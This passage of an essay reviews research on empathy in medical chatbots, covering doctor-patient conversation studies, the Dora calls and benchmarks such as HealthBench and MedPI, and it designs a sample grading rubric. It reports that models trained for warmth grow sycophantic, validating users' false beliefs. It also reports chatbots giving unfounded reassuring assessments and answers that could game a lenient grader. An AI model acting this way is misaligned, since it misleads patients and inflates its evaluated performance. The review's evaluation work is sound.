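Other studies give a better impression of doctors. In *Engagement with emotional concerns in general practice*, GPs engaged with the patient's emotional concerns immediately in 28 of 50 consultations, and later in seven more. *Concerns voiced by patients and GPs' responses during psychosocial visits* found that GPs mostly responded with silence or a minimal acknowledgement, but counted these responses as giving patients room to talk. An "mm" can invite the patient to say more if the doctor is looking at them and waiting, but not if the doctor is scrolling to the next item. Patients can't see a chatbot waiting, so it has to ask them to say more.

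### What makes a reply empathic

Conversation analysts count a response as empathic if it fits what the patient has just said and the patient then accepts it as empathic. Suppose a woman tells her doctor that her knee is bad and she can't get down on the floor with her grandson any more. The doctor could say "That must be hard" about almost any complaint, but "So you're missing out on playing with him" fits only hers. She accepts that response as empathic if she answers, "He's stopped asking me," but treats it as a digression if she answers, "Anyway, it's the left one."

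The second reply restates part of what she said. *Revealing moments* (2001) describes this practice in medical interviews, where it shows patients that the interviewer has heard and understood them. Such replies don't need a separate phase of the visit. In *What do displays of empathy do in palliative care consultations?*, Ford, Hepburn and Parry (2019) studied 37 hospice consultations, focusing on moments when the patient's experience of the illness differed from the doctor's medical view of it, for instance because the patient was sceptical. In those moments, doctors used empathic statements to show they were attending to the patient's experience while continuing a technical task.

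This definition suits chatbots because it can be applied without settling whether they feel anything. One weakness is that a patient may respond warmly to a comforting but false statement, so a warm response shows that the reply worked as empathy, but not that it was good care.

### The Dora calls

In *Empathy as interactional accomplishment in clinical interactions with a conversational agent*, Hazel, Brandt and colleagues (2026) applied the definition to Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients for hospitals. In the calls they studied, Dora checked on people who had recently had cataract surgery. It made no diagnosis, and the patients had their usual appointment with a clinician afterwards. Dora's developer, the British company Ufonia, had updated it several times, so the researchers could compare earlier and later versions.

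Hazel and colleagues looked at the moment near the start of the call when Dora asks how the patient is. In ten excerpts from the earlier calls, patients mostly waited one to two seconds, then said something like "good" or "I'm okay". Their pitch fell or stayed level at the end. They think these patients were treating Dora as a device for logging information.

Patients gave fuller answers to the later version. One said, "not too bad at all. thank you?" Another thanked Dora for asking, and a third asked Dora how it was. Patients' pitch now usually rose at the end of their answers, which in conversation between people can invite the other person to go on. One patient answered, "okay. apart from dry eyes?", so Dora had to determine what to record. Hazel and colleagues conclude that patients were increasingly treating Dora's question as a social one. They say this makes it possible for patients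 to experience the call as empathetic, but they don't claim that Dora produces empathy.

They also acknowledge several limits. They chose the excerpts to illustrate a pattern and didn't count how often it occurred. Some of the callers were testers. The later version had a new voice, quicker responses, a different language model and new instructions, so the study can't show which change made the difference. Four of the six authors work for Ufonia. Patients were still slow to answer in the later version. In the three later excerpts that include Dora's question, the pause lasts 1.2 to 1.7 seconds.

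The wording of the question may explain part of the change. Dora asked "how are you feeling today" in eight of the ten early excerpts and "how are you doing today" in the other two. All three later questions used "doing". Someone who has just had surgery may hear "feeling" as a medical question and "doing" as a greeting, and people routinely say thank you when they return a greeting. One of the two early patients who heard "doing" said thank you.

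Nobody in the excerpts is upset, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in distress. The patient with dry eyes comes closest to raising a worry, but the excerpt ends before Dora replies. The calls show that patients can be sociable with a machine, but they don't show that it can respond well to a frightened person.

### Scoring empathy from the text alone

Most research on chatbot empathy has judged written answers without looking at what the patient did next. In the best-known comparison, Ayers and colleagues (2023) set ChatGPT's answers beside those that physicians had given on a public internet forum. Raters preferred ChatGPT's answers 79% of the time, largely because of their empathy and tone, as Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*

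In a newer comparison, Barone and colleagues used 50 questions from US government health websites and 50 that patients had asked doctors on a consultation website. Software labelled the main emotion in each answer. For the patients' questions, this was "caring" in 33% of the physicians' answers, 82% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 92% of GPT-5's.

The same GPT-5 answers were very hard to read. A standard formula based on sentence and word length put them at a US grade level of 17.6, which means several years of university, and the physicians' answers at 12.5, about the end of high school. With what Barone and colleagues call an "empathy" prompt, GPT-5's score fell to 13.1 on these questions and from 16.9 to 10.0 on the questions from government websites.

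These figures depend heavily on the prompts. The original prompt asked for a formal, scientific tone in the third person, so difficult answers were to be expected. The "empathy" prompt asked for short sentences and common words and didn't mention feelings. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-5 writes more simply when asked to, but it is weak evidence about empathy. The software also labelled 82% of Claude's answers to the website questions "very negative", apparently because it mistook Claude's hedging for negativity.

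People rated the answers too, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the patients' questions:

| Who wrote the answer | Accuracy, rated by experts | Emotional tone, rated by patients |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 5.0 | 4.65 |
| GPT-5, formal prompt | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| GPT-5, plain-language prompt | 3.5 | 4.88 |
| GPT-5, rewriting the physician's answer | 3.0 | 4.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, formal prompt | 5.0 | 4.70 |
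| Claude Sonnet 4.5, plain-language prompt | 1.5 | 4.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewriting the physician's answer | 3.0 | 4.93 |

For both models, experts gave lower accuracy ratings to the versions that patients liked better. The differences between the patients' ratings are small, though, and the experts' ratings are unreliable. For the rewritten answers, the spread of scores is what two experts would produce if one gave a 5 and the other a 1. The table can't establish that a kinder tone makes answers less accurate, but it does suggest that a developer wouldn't notice such a loss from patients' ratings.

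### Kind words in longer conversations

A single answer also can't show whether sympathy comes at the right time. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 12 long conversations from the Oxford-led study in which people asked chatbots about an imagined illness. The experts used a scheme for judging how medical school applicants deal with patients, and found the models polite but poor at organising the conversation and inconsistent in their response to feelings.

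The models sometimes said they were sorry to hear about the first complaint, but offered no sympathy when they later gave alarming information. One told a user playing a 26-year-old new mother that her exhaustion and breathlessness were common symptoms of "angina or a heart attack", without saying how likely either was at her age.

Another conversation earned a high rating for sensitivity. The user had stomach pain, and the model wrote, "Maybe we can figure out what's causing the pain together!" When the user described bad pain that lasted up to an hour after big meals, the model suggested overeating. It later sent an empty message, and the user had to ask whether to see a GP. The warm opening was pleasant, but the user still had to lead most of the conversation.

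Amelung and colleagues recommend that developers put less effort into apologies and condolences and more into training models to gather and provide the context that puts a frightening statement in proportion. For the new mother, the model would ask about bleeding, sleep and chest pain before mentioning her heart, or at least explain why a heart attack was unlikely. They also point out that users disagree about whether they want empathetic language from a model, and that some find pretended emotion offensive. The sample is tiny and the models date from 2024, but the advice doesn't depend on how common the fault is.

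Empathetic wording might still be worthwhile if it led people to say more about what worried them. In *Health Inquiry with AI*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it did with 48 people in mainland China, who talked to a chatbot about imagined health problems. People's replies were five or six Chinese characters longer on average when the chatbot used empathetic wording. But there was no significant increase in how often they asked questions, voiced concerns, stated their own views or volunteered information about their situation.

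Zheng and colleagues suggest that the extra characters may have been politeness. If so, the thanks and return enquiries in the later Dora calls may not mean that patients would confide in Dora either. What people disclosed depended much more on the health problem, with more concerns voiced about mental health than about the other problems, however the chatbot spoke. An experiment of this size could have missed a modest effect, and people have less to confide about an illness they don't have. The experiment also compared empathetic wording with none, so it did not test whether a reply fitted to a person's worry would draw out more than a stock phrase.

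### When comfort sounds like a medical opinion

Comforting phrases can also mislead. In *RECOVER*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) designed a voice assistant that checks on people at home after surgery for gastrointestinal cancer. Five doctors and patient coordinators reviewed test conversations between the assistant and an invented patient. All five wanted the assistant to acknowledge discomfort, but some disliked how it did so. One said that hearing "I'm sorry you [are] feeling this way" from a machine made them cringe.

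Encouragement worried the staff more. In one conversation, the assistant responded to news of a good appetite with "That's great! You are maintaining well." A coordinator objected, "This is an assessment, which the bot is not supposed to do," and added that eating well isn't enough to show a patient is doing well. In another, the assistant said that more frequent bowel movements weren't necessarily a cause for concern, which a colleague called "scary, even!" Yang and colleagues then instructed the assistant not to assess patients' health.

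These are the opinions of five people, but the danger is easy to see. One of the doctors described stoic patients who call their breathlessness manageable when it needs urgent attention. If a chatbot tells such a patient that he is coping brilliantly, he may take it as permission to wait. A general-purpose chatbot can't avoid assessments altogether, because people come to it for them, but it should make them deliberately and with reasons, not as pleasantries.

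### Training for warmth

Warmth can change which facts a model gets right. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations with chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions the same questions, all with known answers.

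The warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on medical exam questions and 7.4 points higher on average across four sets of questions. The average gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

Models trained on cold, concise versions of the same replies did about as well as the original models or better, so training in general didn't seem to be the cause. The warm models did nearly as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

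The results depend on what counts as warmth, and the rewritten replies contained both expressions of empathy and what Ibrahim and colleagues call validating language. A model that learns to validate how people feel may easily learn to validate what they believe. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect the two go together in human writing because people soften the truth to keep a relationship pleasant. Nobody has tested whether a model would become less accurate if it learned only to ask about people's worries. The five models are now old, so developers should repeat the comparison on their own models.

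### A question about eye drops

A 71-year-old man who had a cataract operation ten days ago types, "Can I use ordinary eye drops for dryness? It's healing fine otherwise. My mum went blind, so I fuss about every little thing."

A chatbot with a stock of sympathetic phrases might write, "I'm so sorry to hear about your mum. That must have been incredibly difficult. Dryness is common after cataract surgery, and lubricating drops can help." This treats what happened to his mother only as a sad event in the past. He brought her up to explain why he watches his own eyes so closely, but the reply doesn't ask what he has noticed.

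Or the chatbot could reassure him: "Don't worry, you're healing well! Dryness is completely normal, and cataract surgery is very safe." But it has only his word that he is healing well, and he has just hinted that something bothers him. If he has another symptom, he may now feel foolish mentioning it.

A better reply answers his question and then takes up the worry:

"Artificial tears without preservatives are usually fine, as long as you leave at least five minutes between them and any drops the clinic gave you. You said you fuss about every little thing because your mum went blind. What have you been noticing?"

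The chatbot repeats the user's words and doesn't tell him that he is frightened. Pino and colleagues found that hospice doctors also invited patients to say more in words that didn't assume they had a concern. The user can easily answer "Nothing much, just the dryness", and the chatbot can drop the subject after asking about the usual danger signs.

Suppose he answers that he has seen a lot of new specks since yesterday, and a sort of shadow at one side. These can be signs of a detached retina, which can blind him. The chatbot should tell him to contact the eye clinic or an emergency department immediately, and it shouldn't write a paragraph about how worrying this must be.

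He is more likely to have no such symptom, and might write, "Nothing new. I just lie awake thinking I'll end up like her." The chatbot can say that lying awake over it sounds miserable, and ask whether he knows what caused her blindness. If it was glaucoma, which can run in families, he has a good reason to ask the clinic about his own risk. If he says her cataract operation blinded her and his will do the same, the chatbot should accept the fear but question the prediction. It might write, "It makes sense that you're watching your eyes closely after that. But her operation going wrong doesn't mean yours will."

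### Taking up the worry

When a user mentions a worry, even in passing, the chatbot should answer any question the user asked, refer to the worry in the user's own words, and invite the user to say more. It should offer reassurance only after the user has replied, and only about things the user has reported. It should word medical judgements sympathetically without ever letting sympathy change them.

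Coders who study consultations distinguish cues, which only hint at an unpleasant emotion ("I fuss about every little thing"), from concerns, which state one outright ("I lie awake thinking I'll end up like her"). *Affective communication with patients with limited health literacy in the palliative phase* uses these definitions, and a developer could borrow them to mark where in a transcript the target applies. A chatbot will sometimes mistake an idle remark for a cue, but this will only lead to one unnecessary question.

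The recordings show that doctors often move on from patients' worries without discussing them, and that a sympathetic phrase can help them do this. They don't show that patients get better care when doctors discuss the worry, and no study here tested that with a chatbot. The rule about medical judgements has stronger support, from a controlled experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

Some users will find the question intrusive. Amelung and colleagues noticed that people typed single words at the models or changed the subject without explanation, as they never would with a doctor. The man may only want to know about eye drops, which is why the chatbot answers that first. If he ignores the question about his mother and asks about driving, the chatbot should answer that. But if he mentions her again, he probably does want to talk about her.

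## Do findings about doctors apply to machines?

Analysts identified most of the practices behind these behavioural targets in conversations between people. Asking a chatbot to use them assumes that patients will respond to it roughly as they respond to a doctor. Users sometimes type single words to a model or change the subject without explanation, which gives some reason to doubt this.

### The case for carrying the findings over

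Patients bring their existing ways of talking about illness to a chatbot. They expect questions about symptoms to lead to a diagnosis and a remedy, and familiar wording triggers that expectation. Spagnolli and colleagues based their guidelines for digital health assistants on this idea. For example, doctors open follow-up visits with "How are you?", but it is also an ordinary greeting. When an app asks it, the patient can't tell whether the app is already recording symptoms, so Spagnolli and colleagues advise designers to name the symptom, such as a headache, in the question.

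In their checklist, they also warn against questions that make an optimistic answer seem desirable. A doctor who asks, "You've been taking your tablets, haven't you?" makes it awkward to admit missing a few. Spagnolli and colleagues cite research in which people also gave conversational agents the answers that made them look good, even though nobody needs to feel awkward in front of an app. The guidelines come from studies of doctors and rest on the assumption that the findings apply to machines, so they can't serve as evidence that they do.

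Whether a wording effect transfers from doctors to chatbots depends on why it works. If "any" favours "no" only because of English grammar, it should have the same effect when a chatbot uses it. But a patient may also hear "anything else?" as a hint that the doctor wants to finish, and that hint may be weaker from a chatbot, which has no other patients waiting. The American experiment on "some" and "any" doesn't show which explanation is right. The wording made no apparent difference when British GPs used it, so a chatbot trial that found no effect wouldn't necessarily show that patients respond differently to machines.

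### How people talk to a machine

The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes a study in which 500 people wrote simulated reports of an unusual headache and flu-like symptoms, believing that either a chatbot or a doctor would read them. The reports meant for a chatbot were less useful for judging urgency and about a tenth shorter, averaging 228.7 characters compared with 255.6 for those meant for a doctor. Participants who had the symptoms at the time also wrote less useful reports when they believed a chatbot would read them.

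The averages can't show what people left out, but 27 characters is enough for "and my neck feels stiff too", which could point to meningitis in someone with a bad headache. The researchers suspect that people tell a machine less because they expect it to miss what is particular about their case. They advise developers to show users an example of a good description and to have the chatbot ask for missing details.

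*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) found a different pattern in customer service chats. A language model scored people's messages on six scales. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar than messages to chatbots, but the two groups of messages were equally informative and clear. The results may differ between studies because customers with a missing parcel know which facts matter, while people with a headache often don't and may write more for a doctor in case some of it is important.

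Other research also suggests that people are less polite to machines than to each other. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), fewer than 5% of real users were polite to an assistant, and nearly all the rest were neutral. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) cites earlier work in which people reserved softened, indirect wording for other people.

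This matters for the research on candidate diagnoses, which describes patients who hedge. The man who told his doctor he didn't know whether he had allergies or a cold might type "cat allergy symptoms" to a chatbot. His idea would be easier to spot, but his wording would no longer show that he was unsure. So the chatbot shouldn't assume that blunt wording means conviction. "Antibiotics for sinus" would sound like a demand in a consulting room, but online it may just be the way someone types.

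People who speak to a device make other adjustments. In *VUI-Speak*, Due and Lüchow (2024) studied videos of blind people using Google Home and found that they gradually adapted what they said to suit the device. In *A Voice App Design for Heart Failure Self-management*, patients who used an app to log their measurements changed their volume, pace and tone when it misunderstood them. One said, "I learned how to get into her rhythm," and another noticed that the app often missed "a hundred".

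These patients were adapting to a machine that misheard them, and people have less reason to adapt to better systems. Respondents to a survey in *What should I say?* (2024) thought they changed their sentences more for voice assistants than for AI chat, and Dora's callers became more sociable after its upgrades. Findings about how people talk to machines may therefore go out of date much faster than findings about how they talk to doctors.

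The difference in style also makes human conversations imperfect training material. Zhang and Yu trained one model only on messages to human agents and another on the same messages plus versions rewritten in blunter and more formal styles. The second model was 2.9% more accurate at recognising what chatbot users wanted. A model trained on consultations would similarly learn from patients talking to a doctor, not a chatbot.

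### No licence and no next appointment

Doctors are licensed and must answer for their diagnoses. Readers of medical advice seem to take this into account. A University of Würzburg study found that people rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI was involved, even if they thought a doctor had used the AI. They were also less willing to follow the advice.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reports a similar effect for answers to patients on a public forum. Raters found the chatbot's answers more empathic than the physicians', but they also rated any answer higher if they believed a physician had written it. Chatbot answers labeled as a physician's received the highest ratings. The same sentence may therefore comfort a patient less when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from a doctor.

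These raters may trust chatbots less than the people who choose to consult them. Joe Riley believed an AI report over his oncologist. Sidiropoulou and colleagues argue that a fluent, attentive reply can give a chatbot authority that its evidence doesn't justify. So a chatbot may have too little authority with some users and far too much with others, and developers can't learn from the recordings of doctors how to deal with either group.

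A doctor's continuing responsibility for a patient is harder to replace. A doctor who says "Bring her back on Friday and I'll look at her again" is making a promise that a chatbot can't keep. Sidiropoulou and colleagues point out that a chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the question, the earlier messages or an update to the model. Telling users this in a disclaimer doesn't solve the problem.

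Users may not realise that nobody is monitoring the conversation. Spagnolli and colleagues warn that an assistant can resemble an emergency call handler if it opens by asking how bad a symptom is, so a patient might wait for help that isn't coming. They advise designers to explain what will happen to the information. A general-purpose chatbot could write, "Nobody at your clinic will see this, so you'll need to call them yourself."

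### What typing removes

Patients in a consulting room watch the doctor closely. Barnes and Woods describe Finnish patients who paused or pointed to get the doctor's attention back from the medical record, and British patients who timed their remarks to fit gaps in the doctor's typing. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent* cites research in which eye contact was the strongest influence on patients' views of a doctor's empathy.

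"Any other concerns?" may fail in the clinic partly because doctors ask it while typing or getting up to leave. A chatbot has no body language, so the patient has only the question's wording and its place in the conversation to go on. Asking it late might therefore work better for a chatbot than it does for doctors in the recorded visits.

Being unable to interpret silence is a greater loss. When a GP suggests a tablet and the patient says nothing for two seconds, the GP can guess that the patient is reluctant. A chatbot can't reliably infer reluctance from a two-minute gap, because the user may only have stepped away, so it has to ask outright how the user feels about a suggestion.

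Typing doesn't require chatbots to give long answers. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* looked at written replies to patients' questions. Physicians often began with a series of questions, while the chatbots tended to list possible causes from most to least likely, with an occasional question among them. Both were writing, so the difference comes from how developers built the chatbots, and developers can change it.

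In a consultation, the patient can respond to the diagnosis before hearing about the treatment. A chatbot that sends the diagnosis, the treatment and the warning signs in one message gives the user only one chance to respond. Findings about how patients answer each part may not apply to such a message.

Conversation analysts are more interested in how one turn prepares for the next than in whether the turns sound friendly and informal, which is what companies usually mean when they call their products "conversational." A woman who wants to ask whether she can crush her tablets might first type, "I'm hopeless with big tablets." If the chatbot replies with four sympathetic paragraphs on the importance of taking medicines, it sounds friendly but misses that she was leading up to a question. Replying "What's the trouble with them?" would let her ask it.

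Reeves (2019), in *Conversation considered harmful?*, warns that the idea of conversation causes conceptual problems for interface designers, and suggests "conversation-sensitive design" instead. A designer could take this as advice to borrow only practices that suit the medium. Two practices from Spagnolli and colleagues suit typing well. One is to put a single prompt in each message, and the other is to restate a loosely worded answer in more clinical terms, so that a user who wrote "my hand's gone funny" can say whether she meant numb or weak.

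### No examination, record or prescription pad

A chatbot often has no information beyond what the user types. *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage* reports interviews with staff and patients in Swedish primary care, where patients answer questions about their symptoms in an automated chat, which then passes on a report. A staff member said that some patients don't answer properly when a question seems irrelevant to them. Another thought a hurting stomach was easier to describe than "the mind hurting".

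Doctors can check some of a patient's answers against the medical record. Barnes and Woods describe Danish doctors who did this for drug allergies and other details. A chatbot without the record should say which part of its advice depends on the user's memory. For instance, it could say that a medicine is suitable only if the user has never reacted to penicillin.

Doctors control access to drugs and specialists, so patients take care to show that they had good reason to come. In one British recording that Barnes and Woods cite, a doctor asked a woman with excruciating hip pain whether she had taken anything for it. She said no, then changed her answer and described a treatment that hadn't worked, which showed that she had tried to manage without help. Chatbots don't control that access and their users have no visit to justify, so users might leave out a failed treatment. Because that information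 is medically useful, the chatbot would have to ask what they have tried.

The research on antibiotics also comes from consultations in which the doctor could grant or refuse the drug. Someone who asks a chatbot about antibiotics has less to gain by pressing it. But if a health service uses a chatbot to decide who gets an appointment, users again have a reason to make their symptoms sound worse.

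### What people want from a chatbot

Many users don't want a complete consultation. Someone who wants a word in a letter explained, for example, doesn't need to give a full medical history. In survey comments reported in *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*, 22 people valued help making sense of symptoms, 21 liked getting information without an appointment, and 19 used the advice to decide whether and how soon to seek care. Another 23 wrote that chatbots should never replace a professional diagnosis. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people often use a chatbot to prepare for a visit or find out whether they need one.

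Ashwin Ramaswamy, the urologist whose team tested ChatGPT Health, thinks patients are mainly looking for "relief from the burden of uncertainty". In an interview for *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026), he recalls a patient waiting for a biopsy result on a bladder mass. He says he would have told the man not to think about it, while a chatbot would have listed cancer, irritation and inflammation and caused him three days of anxiety.

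That is one doctor's opinion, and few people can stop thinking about a possible cancer because someone tells them to. But if the doctor is right about what users want, they will tend to rate false reassurance highly. The chatbot could tell this patient that nothing he reads can settle the question before the result arrives. It could then ask when he expects the result and whether he has any symptoms that need attention before then.

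### Whose customs a worldwide chatbot would follow

Most of the recordings are American or British, but some findings hold more widely. Doctors in British, American, Korean and Vietnamese consultations all begin differently for a new problem than for a follow-up. Other habits vary by country. Park, who studied Korean doctors, thinks their habit of starting by asking where it hurts may reflect a cultural preference for getting on with the task. In a comparison of patients' responses to treatment recommendations, Americans were more likely to negotiate for a prescription and British patients were more likely to resist one.

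Developers who ignore these differences will probably build in American customs, because so many of the findings that would shape their targets come from American studies. Matching the customs to the user's language wouldn't solve the problem. The Vietnamese recordings in Barnes and Woods's review come from Australia, and the Arabic ones from Britain. A woman who writes in Vietnamese may be registered with a doctor in Melbourne and need to know how to get help there. Translation can also lose the effect a developer is trying to copy, because other languages may have no pair of words that works like "some" and "any".

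Recordings also show what doctors in a country do, which may not be what their patients want. Korean patients might welcome an open first question, or find it vague. The chatbot can start with a question that allows either a short or a long answer, then follow the user's lead on length, formality and how much to discuss. Danger signs are the same in every country, so it should ask about them whatever the local custom. It should ask where the user is before telling them who to call.

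### Average practice and good practice

Doctors in the recordings often fall short of their own guidance. In British diabetes check-ups, nurses worked through a checklist and neglected patients' concerns. Studies of goal-setting by Dutch nurses and shared decision-making in Finland found that the recommended practices were missing or differed from what the policy intended. A model trained to reproduce ordinary consultations would learn these faults, and because most doctors don't ask about further concerns, it would rarely ask about them either.

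Communication guidance for doctors isn't a safe model for chatbots. Training courses recommend asking "Any questions?", which is unproductive, and summarising, which Barnes and Woods note can stop patients from saying more. Some advice fails in practice because it is based on a misunderstanding of how talk works.

The useful findings come from comparing doctors who did the same job in different ways and looking at what patients did next, so they don't depend on the average doctor being good. A chatbot can copy the few doctors who asked early about other concerns rather than the many who didn't ask. Some faults may also come from working conditions that a chatbot doesn't share. For example, a GP who is running 40 minutes late has a reason to leave out the warning signs.

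### Which findings carry over

Some findings will probably hold for chatbots, mostly because they depend on what the words tell the patient:

- Patients leave out concerns and relevant facts unless someone asks. Chatbot users do this too, and the Würzburg experiment suggests that they give a machine even less.
- Advice to come back "if there are any problems" is hard to follow. It lacks a sign, a date and a place to go, and that is true whoever gives it.
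- Reasons help patients correct a diagnosis. A user can compare a stated reason with her own symptoms even if she doesn't trust the chatbot.
- Patients whose own explanation gets no reply can't tell whether anyone considered it. A chatbot's answer that leaves it out is just as uninformative.

Other findings need testing again with chatbots, because the speaker or the medium may be part of the cause:

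- "Something else" brought out more concerns than "anything else" in America. The grammar should carry over to a screen, but any impression that the doctor is in a hurry may not.
- Patients hint at the diagnosis or treatment they have in mind. People seem to be blunter with machines, so a chatbot trained to look for hints may find some that aren't there.
- Parents resist less when the doctor recommends a remedy than when the doctor rules out antibiotics. Those doctors controlled the drug, and the parents couldn't skip ahead to the refusal.
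- A warning prepares patients for bad news. In a typed message, the reader may see the news first.
- A reply fitted to the patient's own words comes across as empathic. People rate the same words lower when they think a machine wrote them.

The remaining practices depend on a human clinician:

- Online commentary on an examination requires someone who can see the ear or hear the chest.
- "I'm going to start you on Bactrim" works only for someone with the right to prescribe it.
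- An offer to look at the child again on Friday needs a person who will still be responsible for her then.
- Hospice doctors can use a patient's face and silences to judge whether to keep talking about death. A chatbot in a typed conversation has neither.

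## Turning the findings into training rules and tests

Advice like "take patients' ideas seriously" is too vague to train a model on, so someone has to decide which answers to reward and how to check that the training worked. For example, one finding that will probably hold for chatbots is that patients can't tell whether a doctor considered their explanation if the doctor never responds to it.

### From an unanswered idea to a test

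The rule for a chatbot could be: "If the user has suggested a cause for their symptoms, however tentatively, say in your first assessment how likely it is, and give a reason from their own account." The rule doesn't apply while the chatbot is still asking questions, because it has nothing to assess yet. In an emergency, the chatbot should tell the user to call an ambulance and discuss their suggested cause later.

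To score answers, the developer needs a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. This one could have four:

- Five points if the first assessment names the user's suggested cause and says how likely it is.
- Five points if it supports this with something the user reported that makes the cause more or less likely.
- Minus eight if it treats the cause as certain, or as ruled out, when the user's account doesn't settle the matter.
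- Minus three if it credits the user with an idea they never had.

In the test conversation, a simulated 50-year-old patient types that he has had a dry cough for six weeks. When the chatbot asks about other illnesses, he mentions high blood pressure and adds, "I started new tablets in the spring, so maybe it's them." He names the tablets only if the chatbot asks. In one version they are ramipril, a well-known cause of dry cough, and in the other they are amlodipine, which rarely causes it.

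A chatbot passes if it calls the tablets a likely cause in the ramipril version and an unlikely one in the amlodipine version. Either way, it should tell him to see a doctor about a cough that has lasted six weeks, and not to stop the tablets on his own. In a third version, he takes ramipril but doesn't suspect the tablets. The chatbot should still raise the possibility, but make clear that the suggestion is its own.

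A model could score well on this test without helping him. It might write, "You wondered about your tablets, and that's a really good thought. Some medicines do cause coughs." This sounds attentive, and a lenient grader might give it full marks, but the patient learns nothing about his own tablets. Comparing the versions reveals the problem, because the same sentences would appear in both. A model could also bury the tablets ninth in a list of twelve causes, with a reason for each.

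To catch that, the developer can have the simulated patient raise the tablets again whenever he can't tell what the chatbot's assessment of them is. If he has to ask "So is it the tablets or not?", the chatbot has failed, whatever its rubric score. Conversation analysts likewise look at a patient's next turn to see how the patient understood the previous one.

### HealthBench and the single reply

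HealthBench, the best-known test of medical chatbots, was released by OpenAI in 2025 and contains 5,000 health conversations in 49 languages. The model being tested writes only the reply to the user's last message, and the conversation ends there. According to the news site TechRound, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries, whose checklists contain 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty for bad advice. Another model, GPT-4.1, scores the replies.

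The benchmark's conversations fall into seven themes, including asking for missing context and responding under uncertainty. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that the best models' average scores doubled within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower and they still didn't reliably ask for context. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 already outscored physicians' own answers when the benchmark launched.

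OpenAI followed it in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which covers the work of clinicians. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, in Becker's Physician Leadership, gives scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone, and 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and internet access. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5, according to LLM Reference's tracking page, *HealthBench Professional*. The scores would be higher on ordinary questions, because about a third of the examples come from physicians who were looking for weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5.

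HealthBench can reward several of the behaviours that the recordings support, such as asking for a missing fact, giving a reason for doubt or naming a warning sign. But doctors often disagree about whether a reply has done these things. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged the same reply on the same criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases, 30.0% of those about seeking context and 19.2% of those about hedging.

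The odds that doctors disagreed were about two and a half times as high when the user's question was ambiguous or lacked context, but no higher when the medical answer itself was uncertain. Doctors seem to find it easier to agree on how to talk about a doubtful diagnosis than on whether a chatbot should have asked another question. A criterion like "asks for relevant information" will therefore get inconsistent marks, while a specific one like "asks which tablets the user takes" leaves less room for disagreement.

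Specific criteria also catch more errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers from o3 and had another model insert a single clinical error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed warning. They then scored the original and altered answers with the same rubric, and the most common result was a tie. HealthBench's rubrics scored 0.599 at distinguishing the original answers from the altered ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

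HealthBench Professional did little better than chance at catching the errors, perhaps because it has about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 in HealthBench. Clinical reviewers who checked a sample thought in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The rubrics worked best when a criterion named the specific fact the error had altered. The rubric for the cough should therefore mention ramipril, and a doctor should still read some of the answers that pass.

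### MedPI and the order of turns

*MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) tested whole consultations. Nine models played the doctor in 7,097 typed conversations with 366 simulated patients, and other models scored the conversations from 1 to 4. The test has 105 dimensions, some of which apply only to certain kinds of visit. The dimensions cover medical knowledge and safety, as well as "turn pacing" (whether the doctor pauses for the patient or delivers a monologue) and "question management" (whether the doctor asks clear, single questions in a logical order).

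GPT-5 did best on most medical skills but scored only 60–70% on core medical competence and patient safety. OpenAI's models and Grok-4 scored 20% or less on turn pacing and question management. The two Claude models had their worst results, 15% or less, on parts of differential diagnosis (working out what else could explain the symptoms). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fewest very low scores, but the models judging the results were also from the Gemini 2.5 family. Nobody has yet checked how closely these judges agree with medical experts on all 105 dimensions.

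MedPI comes closer than HealthBench to measuring what conversation analysts study, but a score for a whole conversation may not reflect when things happened. A chatbot that asks about other concerns at the start could get the same score as one that asks after a long explanation, even though late questions brought out little in the clinic. One of MedPI's dimensions also measures whether the doctor's statements contradict earlier ones, so a model that rightly changes its assessment after hearing of a new symptom might lose points.

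HealthBench can include a conversation in which the patient has already mentioned his tablets, and a criterion for whether the reply addresses them. But it can't test whether the model would still account for them after three more questions of its own, or how it would respond if he objected to the answer.

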